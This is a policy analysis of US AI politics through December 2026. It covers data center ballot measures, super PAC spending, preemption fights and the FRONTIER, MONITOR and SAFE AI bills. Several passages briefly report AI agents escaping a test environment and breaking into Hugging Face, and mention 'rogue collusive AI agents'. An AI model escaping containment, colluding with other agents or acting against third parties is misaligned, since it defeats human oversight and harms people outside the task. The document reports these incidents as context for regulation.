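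James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Texas Senate race, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The research group Good Jobs First put the cost of the exemption at close to $3.3 billion, as Ruddock (2026) reported in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Ending the exemption would make data centers more expensive but would not ban them. The decision belongs to the Texas legislature, so Talarico will have no vote on it as a US senator. The issue may still have helped him. A community organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who said they had no money for schools and then gave billions to data centers.

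In Ohio, Democrats won the governorship and a Senate seat. Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate race, made data centers a central theme and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). This was a way to attack Husted rather than a policy proposal. The incoming governors of Ohio, Texas and Georgia have taken hard-line stances on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

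Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, called for a statewide pause on data center construction. Democrats also won a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission, which gave them control of it for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates electricity rates, so its members can decide how to divide the cost of new power plants between data centers and households. The commission race got far less attention than the governor's race, but it may affect electric bills sooner.

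Some winning candidates elsewhere had similar proposals. Hannah Pingree, Maine's incoming governor, wanted a pause. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, linked data centers to the cost of living and supported a local moratorium and federal regulation.

These proposals all deal with data centers and who pays for them. None depends on the claim that AI might escape human control, and none would limit how capable a model may be. The candidates may still have taken that danger seriously. A governor can refuse a permit or try to change a tax, but has little influence over what a company trains in another state. Senators could vote for limits on models, so Talarico's focus on a state tax break is stronger evidence of his priorities.

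Yet the election results could slow AI development whatever the voters' reasons were. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of the country's planned capacity. One Texas site under construction is meant to reach 6,400 megawatts and mostly serve Anthropic. If Hinojosa stopped work there, Anthropic would lose the same computing power whether her reason was to protect the water supply or fear of superintelligence. However, the company could look for a site in another state, where the moratorium would not apply.

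### Super PACs and the Alex Bores race

Leading the Future, the AI industry's best-known super PAC, started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group wanted a single set of light federal rules instead of different laws in each state. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

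The super PAC and its affiliates spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona. One affiliate, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio. The group spent at least $2.54 million on television, according to an analysis by the website DeSmog that Ruddock cites. Ruddock thought the industry's groups had little to show for their money after election night. Advertising may work better on voters who know nothing about a candidate than on those who have already made up their minds about a building near their home.

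Groups that wanted stronger rules had less money than their opponents. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, part of a network that Brad Carson founded with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The fight was partly between AI companies, since Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded one side and Anthropic funded the other. Even so, Brockman joined Sam Altman in proposing some limits at the end of November.

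Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target in November 2025. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat.

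The super PAC's network ran advertisements attacking Bores over his earlier job at Palantir, rather than over AI safety. Immigration authorities use Palantir's software to find people to deport, and Bores said he had quit over that work. The attack was odd for a group that took money from a Palantir co-founder, but it made sense as a tactic because most Democrats in Manhattan disliked Trump's deportations, and few would have turned against a candidate for regulating AI companies.

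Bores lost the primary in June 2026. His defeat does not show that voters rejected AI rules, because the advertisements gave them a different reason to oppose him. It also does not prove that the advertisements worked, because several well-known candidates sought the open seat and Bores might have lost without any outside spending. The attacks also brought him attention that a state legislator would not normally get. Finding out whether they hurt him more than they helped would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements.

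His defeat could still have helped the super PAC if it had convinced other politicians that sponsoring an AI law was politically dangerous, but there is little sign that it convinced Democrats. By September, many of the party's most ambitious politicians were calling for such laws, and some were competing to announce them first.

### What the results prove

The wins in Texas, Ohio and Georgia are weak evidence about AI because Democrats did well almost everywhere. By the afternoon of 5 November they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. A Democrat who never mentioned data centers also had a good chance of winning. Ruddock, who sympathises with the opponents of data centers, acknowledges that statewide races rarely depend on one issue, and lists the cost of groceries, corruption and violence by immigration agents among voters'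 other concerns. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centers with similar Democrats who did not.

The national swing explains much less of the local results. Ballot measures have no party label, and in most of Ohio a margin like Trenton's needs support from both parties. Suppose that 60 of every 100 voters in a town are Republicans and the other 40 all support a ban. To win 80% of the vote, the ban would also need 40 of the 60 Republicans, or two thirds.

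Selection is a bigger problem with treating 46 of 47 as a national verdict, because towns where people welcome a data center, or where nobody has proposed one, have no reason to hold a vote. By late September, 31 of the 38 measures then planned or decided had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on each of two bond plans.

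Broader surveys suggest that selection widened the margins but didn't change which side was ahead. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. An NBC News exit poll found that 76% of voters would oppose one in their community, somewhat more than national polls had found earlier in the year. People who oppose a data center nearby may still want one built elsewhere.

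How much the issue mattered to voters is less clear. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% of registered voters rated limits on data centers as very important or the most important issue. The NBC exit poll found that 56% considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet in early summer only 6% of voters had put AI among their two most important issues.

The alarm in September may have raised the later figures, but the questions also differed. A voter could name prices and health care as their top two concerns and still call limits on data centers "very important" and AI a "major factor". The 42% is therefore good evidence that many voters cared about the issue, but not that it decided how they voted. NBC also asked about AI and data centers together, so a voter worried only about the local water supply could have given the same answer as one worried only about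 extinction.

### How Democrats read the results for 2028

After the election, many Democrats thought that AI could help them win the presidency. Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence ban, called the revolt against data centers "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". At a party conference in Denver ten days after the election, the data analyst David Shor said that "we're watching the birth of a new political issue before our eyes". He thought AI was a rare issue on which voters in both parties wanted regulation.

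Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, said that neither party had an advantage on AI at the start of the campaign, but that Trump's support for the industry had given Democrats one. His group, which announced a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI, has an interest in telling Democrats that the issue matters. Any Democratic advantage may disappear if Republicans such as Ron DeSantis move further from Trump on AI.

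Possible presidential candidates had begun to talk more about technology before the election. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation, analyzed nearly 30,000 posts on X from accounts linked to 21 of these candidates. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, and in press releases only jobs and the economy came up more often. The analysis counted technology in general, and phone bans in schools were among the most common subjects, so mentions of AI itself may have risen less.

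Some of the change was a response to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. Within a day at least 22 elected politicians, all but three of them Democrats, had replied with calls for regulation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (The Big Picture and Beeton, 2026). The politicians included Chris Murphy, Ro Khanna and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois.

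Their proposals addressed dangerous models, unlike those of the Democrats who won in Texas and Georgia. Murphy accused AI companies of "a blind race to build a death machine first", but wanted regulation that would let research continue. Khanna proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, and protection for whistleblowers. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, said on television that "of course" AI threatens humanity, and he too pointed to how the government regulates nuclear energy and aviation.

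Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Casar are AI populists, who present AI as a conflict between ordinary people and a few rich owners. They want safety rules, but they also see the owners' power as part of the problem. Requiring a licence for each new model would not satisfy them if the same billionaires kept the profits and decided whom to lay off. Democrats who want narrower rules can accept rich owners as long as someone checks what they build. Khanna belongs partly to both groups, since he shares the populists' worries about wealth but not their support for a data center moratorium.

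The midterms gave the populists better evidence that their approach wins votes. People in both Republican and Democratic towns turned out against specific projects, and they could see what they were voting to stop. A certification system for AI models would not lower anyone's electric bill, and most voters would never notice it working. But the evidence covers only part of the populists' programme, because nobody voted on public ownership of AI companies or a robot tax. A Republican farmer who helped ban a data center may want neither.

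A narrower safety law requires a smaller commitment from its supporters, which could make it easier to pass with Republican votes. It could also be easier to defend if AI starts to deliver the medical advances that companies promise, because its sponsors would not have tried to stop the technology. Its weakness in a campaign is that voters would not see the accidents it prevented. Maddie Kriger of Tomorrow Together expected there could be "more and worse AI incidents" within a year. Another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, or something more harmful, would make the case for testing models easier to explain. No American electorate has yet had the chance to vote directly on such a law.

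## What the warnings have changed in federal and state law

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting how capable an AI model may be or how fast companies may improve one. The bills under discussion had changed a great deal, though, and the change is easiest to measure on preemption of state laws. In June 2025 Republicans wanted to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years and offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Eighteen months later, the three most serious safety bills, none of which is law, would all leave stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

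### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

Republicans put the ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. But the Byrd rule bars provisions that do not mainly affect spending or revenue from these bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee made the ban a condition of funding. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, states that wanted money from a federal broadband programme would have had to comply with the ban.

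On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort, argued that states needed their laws to protect children and musicians. The vote came three months before Sanders's jobs report and a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so resistance to preemption predates his campaign to slow AI.

Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some broadband money, but it could not cancel their laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

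In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. California would have lost a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

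The draft would also have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This seems to mean replacing them with a federal version that state attorneys general could still enforce.

Brad Carson, whose group campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. If Congress chose 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a federal floor but would have to accept 15 days under a ceiling.

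Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so it makes some sense for one government to regulate the training. The cost of a patchwork depends on whether the rules conflict or merely differ. A company can satisfy both California and New York by reporting within 72 hours, but 50 separate audits of the same model would be expensive and would probably not make it proportionally safer.

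People who wanted safety rules disagreed about whether to amend the draft or oppose it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Many observers expected the draft to die in committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

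Seven weeks after releasing the draft, its six sponsors, three from each party, introduced only its core provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. One blogger who had hoped Congress would speed up titled a post about the bill *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would have overridden new state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) treated this narrower preemption as an answer to critics of the draft.

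The sponsors also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. Both versions set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft, unlike state laws, did not require all the harm to come from a single incident. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) added that requirement. If a model helped criminals carry out 30 unrelated attacks that each did $50 million in damage, the $1.5 billion total would exceed the threshold under the June draft but not under the July text, which would count each attack separately.

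Broad preemption came up again in September, when Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would override state AI laws, Stan reported. In exchange, AI companies would owe the public a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm (a duty of care), and the government could block unsafe models. Days earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The Senate did not pass one before the election.

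| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal safety rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ban tied to broadband money | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | None directly, but federal lawyers would sue states | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, audits and fines |
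| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures | Audits, incident reports and a power to suspend a model |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | No stronger state laws | A new regulator and a power to block dangerous models |

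### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Four Democrats and one Republican led the bills under discussion in December. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, along with Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft.

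| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Approval before release | No licence needed, but the government could block a dangerous model | Required | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |
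| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The government could limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development |

The choice between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the regulator approved it, while under the FRONTIER Act a company could release the model unless the regulator blocked it. A licence therefore protects the public better when the regulator is inattentive, but it also gives companies more reason to fear delays.

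The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills, according to Hashim and colleagues, because the government would test models itself and companies would have to meet binding safety standards. The tests would include models that a company intended to use only internally, which Josh Hawley's testing bill does not cover. An evaluator could have asked OpenAI how it planned to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents escaped during a test. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so OpenAI might have had to pay for Hugging Face's losses.

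The bill dealt more directly with the speed of AI progress than any earlier one. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could limit a company's "rate of growth in capabilities" or what the company puts into development. For example, CAISI could let each company at most triple the computing used for its largest training run each year. But if better algorithms also doubled what each operation achieved every year, the company's effective computing could still grow sixfold a year. CAISI could limit capabilities instead, but it would then need a measure that companies could not easily game.

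CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. That is close to the narrow ban on recursive self-improvement that Greg Casar suggested after the midterms, except that CAISI, rather than Congress, would decide whether to impose it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, most of the rules would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. Sanders's ban on superintelligence would pause advanced models immediately.

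All three bills will lapse in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but even those had not reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What the White House did without a new law

The Trump administration began to take AI risks more seriously before Congress did. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. For months before, officials had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and mostly tried to override state safety laws.

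In early June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Companies could give agencies access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls this a licensing system in practice.

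Export controls let the government require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners. They are best known for keeping weapons and sensitive equipment from rival countries. An online AI model usually has foreign customers from the day it launches, so a company that cannot reliably exclude them may have to withdraw the model from Americans too.

For 19 days, the government kept a leading company from selling its best models, without a vote in Congress. This is the clearest case of Washington holding back frontier AI, and it was probably a response to the models' hacking ability rather than to a fear of superintelligence. It also shows the weakness of relying on the executive branch. Companies had no published standard to meet, and a president with this much discretion can also allow the release of a dangerous model. In November the administration was still refusing to release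 information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The MONITOR Act would formalize the executive branch's role.

The White House then sought promises from the companies. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised questions about enforcement before the terms were public. At the end of September, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Because the commitment is only morally binding, no court will enforce it.

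A White House task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. In early December it announced the dates by which the companies had agreed to act. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
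- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is complying.

The companies did not agree on a deadline for the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, publish nothing for a year, and still keep its promise. But auditors with real access could learn things that outsiders cannot, and Congress could later make the audits compulsory. The companies also have some reason to cooperate after what happened to Anthropic in June.

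### Three state laws and many local halts

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws do not limit how capable a model can be, so a company could publish its safety plan, report an accident on time and still train a more powerful model.

The states' focus on transparency predates the alarm of 2026. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, state legislators were putting more emphasis on transparency and less on making developers liable for harm, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both came out of this change.

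Local governments have gone further by stopping construction. Rogelberg reported that Ohio had 125 local data center moratoriums by the midterms, though a proposed statewide ban there did not reach the 2026 ballot. Texas has had something like a statewide halt since Governor Greg Abbott's order on permits in September.

These halts affect the AI industry more immediately than the three state laws do, although a developer can often look for a site elsewhere. Even if preemption had passed, towns would probably still have been free to reject data centers. The June draft would have overridden laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, and zoning rules regulate land. In his December 2025 order, Trump also asked for a federal law that would leave most state rules on data centers in place.

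### Whether Sanders made other bills look moderate

Carson's warning that "plan B is Bernie" suggests one reason federal bills became stronger. If Sanders was proposing to halt construction and ban superintelligence, a bill that only required tests might look like a reasonable compromise.

Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), studied donations to American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. He found that outside funding for moderate groups grew as radical ones became more prominent, and argued that donors were supporting the moderates as an alternative. The effect can also be negative if people associate the whole movement with its most radical members.

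Experiments give less support to the idea that Sanders had this effect. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it made radical demands. Sanders's demands are radical, but he pursues them with bills, speeches and press conferences.

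The experiments measured public support for activist groups, though, and Carson was talking about bargaining among politicians. A threat can change a negotiation without changing anyone's opinion of the moderate side, but only if opponents think it might be carried out. Sanders's data center bill was a weak threat because it never gained a second sponsor in the Senate. The local bans were more credible because towns were already passing them.

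The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Sanders announced his superintelligence ban on 3 September, but the Senate draft reported eleven days later would still have overridden state laws. If his ban had made milder bills look safe, more Republicans should have backed them afterwards. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July, but by December Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised version, and Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

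That comparison is imperfect because the bills also became stricter. Maloy's support for the strictest of the three is some evidence that what counted as a moderate bill had changed, but it doesn't show that Sanders caused the change. In California, a milder law in 2025 similarly followed a stricter bill in 2024, but legislators there may simply have learned what the governor would sign.

### Whether incidents and warnings did more

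The sponsors mostly credit events and experts. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years, but that researchers were now losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He published this on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

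Politicians have reason to say this whatever their motives, since few would admit to responding to Sanders or to a poll. Their bills are better evidence of those motives. The SAFE AI Act covers models used inside a company and makes developers liable for harm to third parties, which addresses the two problems that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

Its limits on the pace of progress seem to follow the industry's own warnings. "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees, asked the government to help develop tools for a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research. More than 1,300 people signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists. Rep. Whitesides's office presents another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to the statement. That bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can design their successors.

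Groups on the left and right wrote to the Senate on 16 September, citing the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts, according to ARI. They asked for mandatory independent audits and tests before companies used a model, even internally. The later bills included similar ideas.

However, these events do not fully explain why preemption disappeared, because alarm about AI was compatible with overriding state laws. The Senate draft, which came after the break-in and just after Amodei's warning, combined a power to block models with broad preemption.

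### Whether data centers and the election mattered

Voters' anger over data centers explains little of what is in the three bills, whose main provisions concern tests, standards and dangerous models. None of the SAFE AI sponsors mentioned data centers, water or electricity costs when they released their outline. If the bills were mainly a response to the ballot measures, they would probably include some protection for households from higher costs.

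The election explains the timing better. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline 16 days after the vote, and Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Democrats will take control of Congress in January, Hashim and colleagues report, so they have less need to offer preemption to Republican committee chairs. This would be true even if voters had elected them for reasons unrelated to AI, such as grocery prices.

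Trahan is the best test because she worked on three versions of the same plan. In June she accepted three years of broad preemption. In July, after safety groups had campaigned against the draft, she accepted much narrower preemption. By December she had dropped preemption in favor of stronger state laws, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, although she said they were still talking. The July change came before Sanders announced his ban and before the election, so the most likely cause is pressure from groups defending state laws. The December change may have more to do with whose votes she expected to need in 2027.

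### The risk of tying safety to one party

Some supporters of AI safety laws worry that Sanders makes them harder to pass. A Republican who fears superintelligence but opposes the economic and climate conditions in Sanders's data center bill has to reject it, and may begin to see AI safety as a cause of the left. In late September, Nix (2026) found in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that members of Congress agreed little about what to do, even as pressure to act grew.

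Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI has taken the cautious side of this argument. He praised the June draft for being bipartisan and for covering catastrophic risk and loss of control, though he opposed its preemption. He later declined to endorse Sanders's ban. Carson was more willing to use Sanders as leverage, but he too demanded safety rules rather than public ownership or a shorter working week. Trippenbach and colleagues come closer to defending a broad campaign, since they advise safety groups to build support by appealing to worries about jobs and children.

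The history of the FRONTIER Act supports Steinhauser's caution. The June draft covered both model safety and the workforce. In July its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately, and all three Republicans stayed on. The SAFE AI Act, also a safety bill, attracted one Republican sponsor. Maloy said she liked that it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to add safeguards, so protecting state laws can attract conservatives as well as Democrats.

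Partisanship could also help if both parties compete for voters who want AI to slow down. Even if they compete for credit, politicians who want the same policy may find it easier to pass than politicians who disagree about whether it is needed. Hashim and colleagues mention two Transformer articles about the 2028 election. In one, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the United States move fast. In the other, Trahan argued that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to act.

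A party can sometimes pass a broad economic programme alone through the budget process, which avoids the need for 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats did this in 2022 with the Inflation Reduction Act, which combined climate subsidies, health care and taxes and passed without any Republican votes. Three years later Republicans repealed many of the climate measures. AI safety rules would be harder to pass this way, because the Byrd rule, which had complicated the Republican ban on state AI laws, would keep most licences, tests and limits on AI models out of a budget bill. Democrats could try to tax AI companies through a budget bill in 2027, but Trump could veto it, and to regulate frontier models they would also need the votes of Republican senators.
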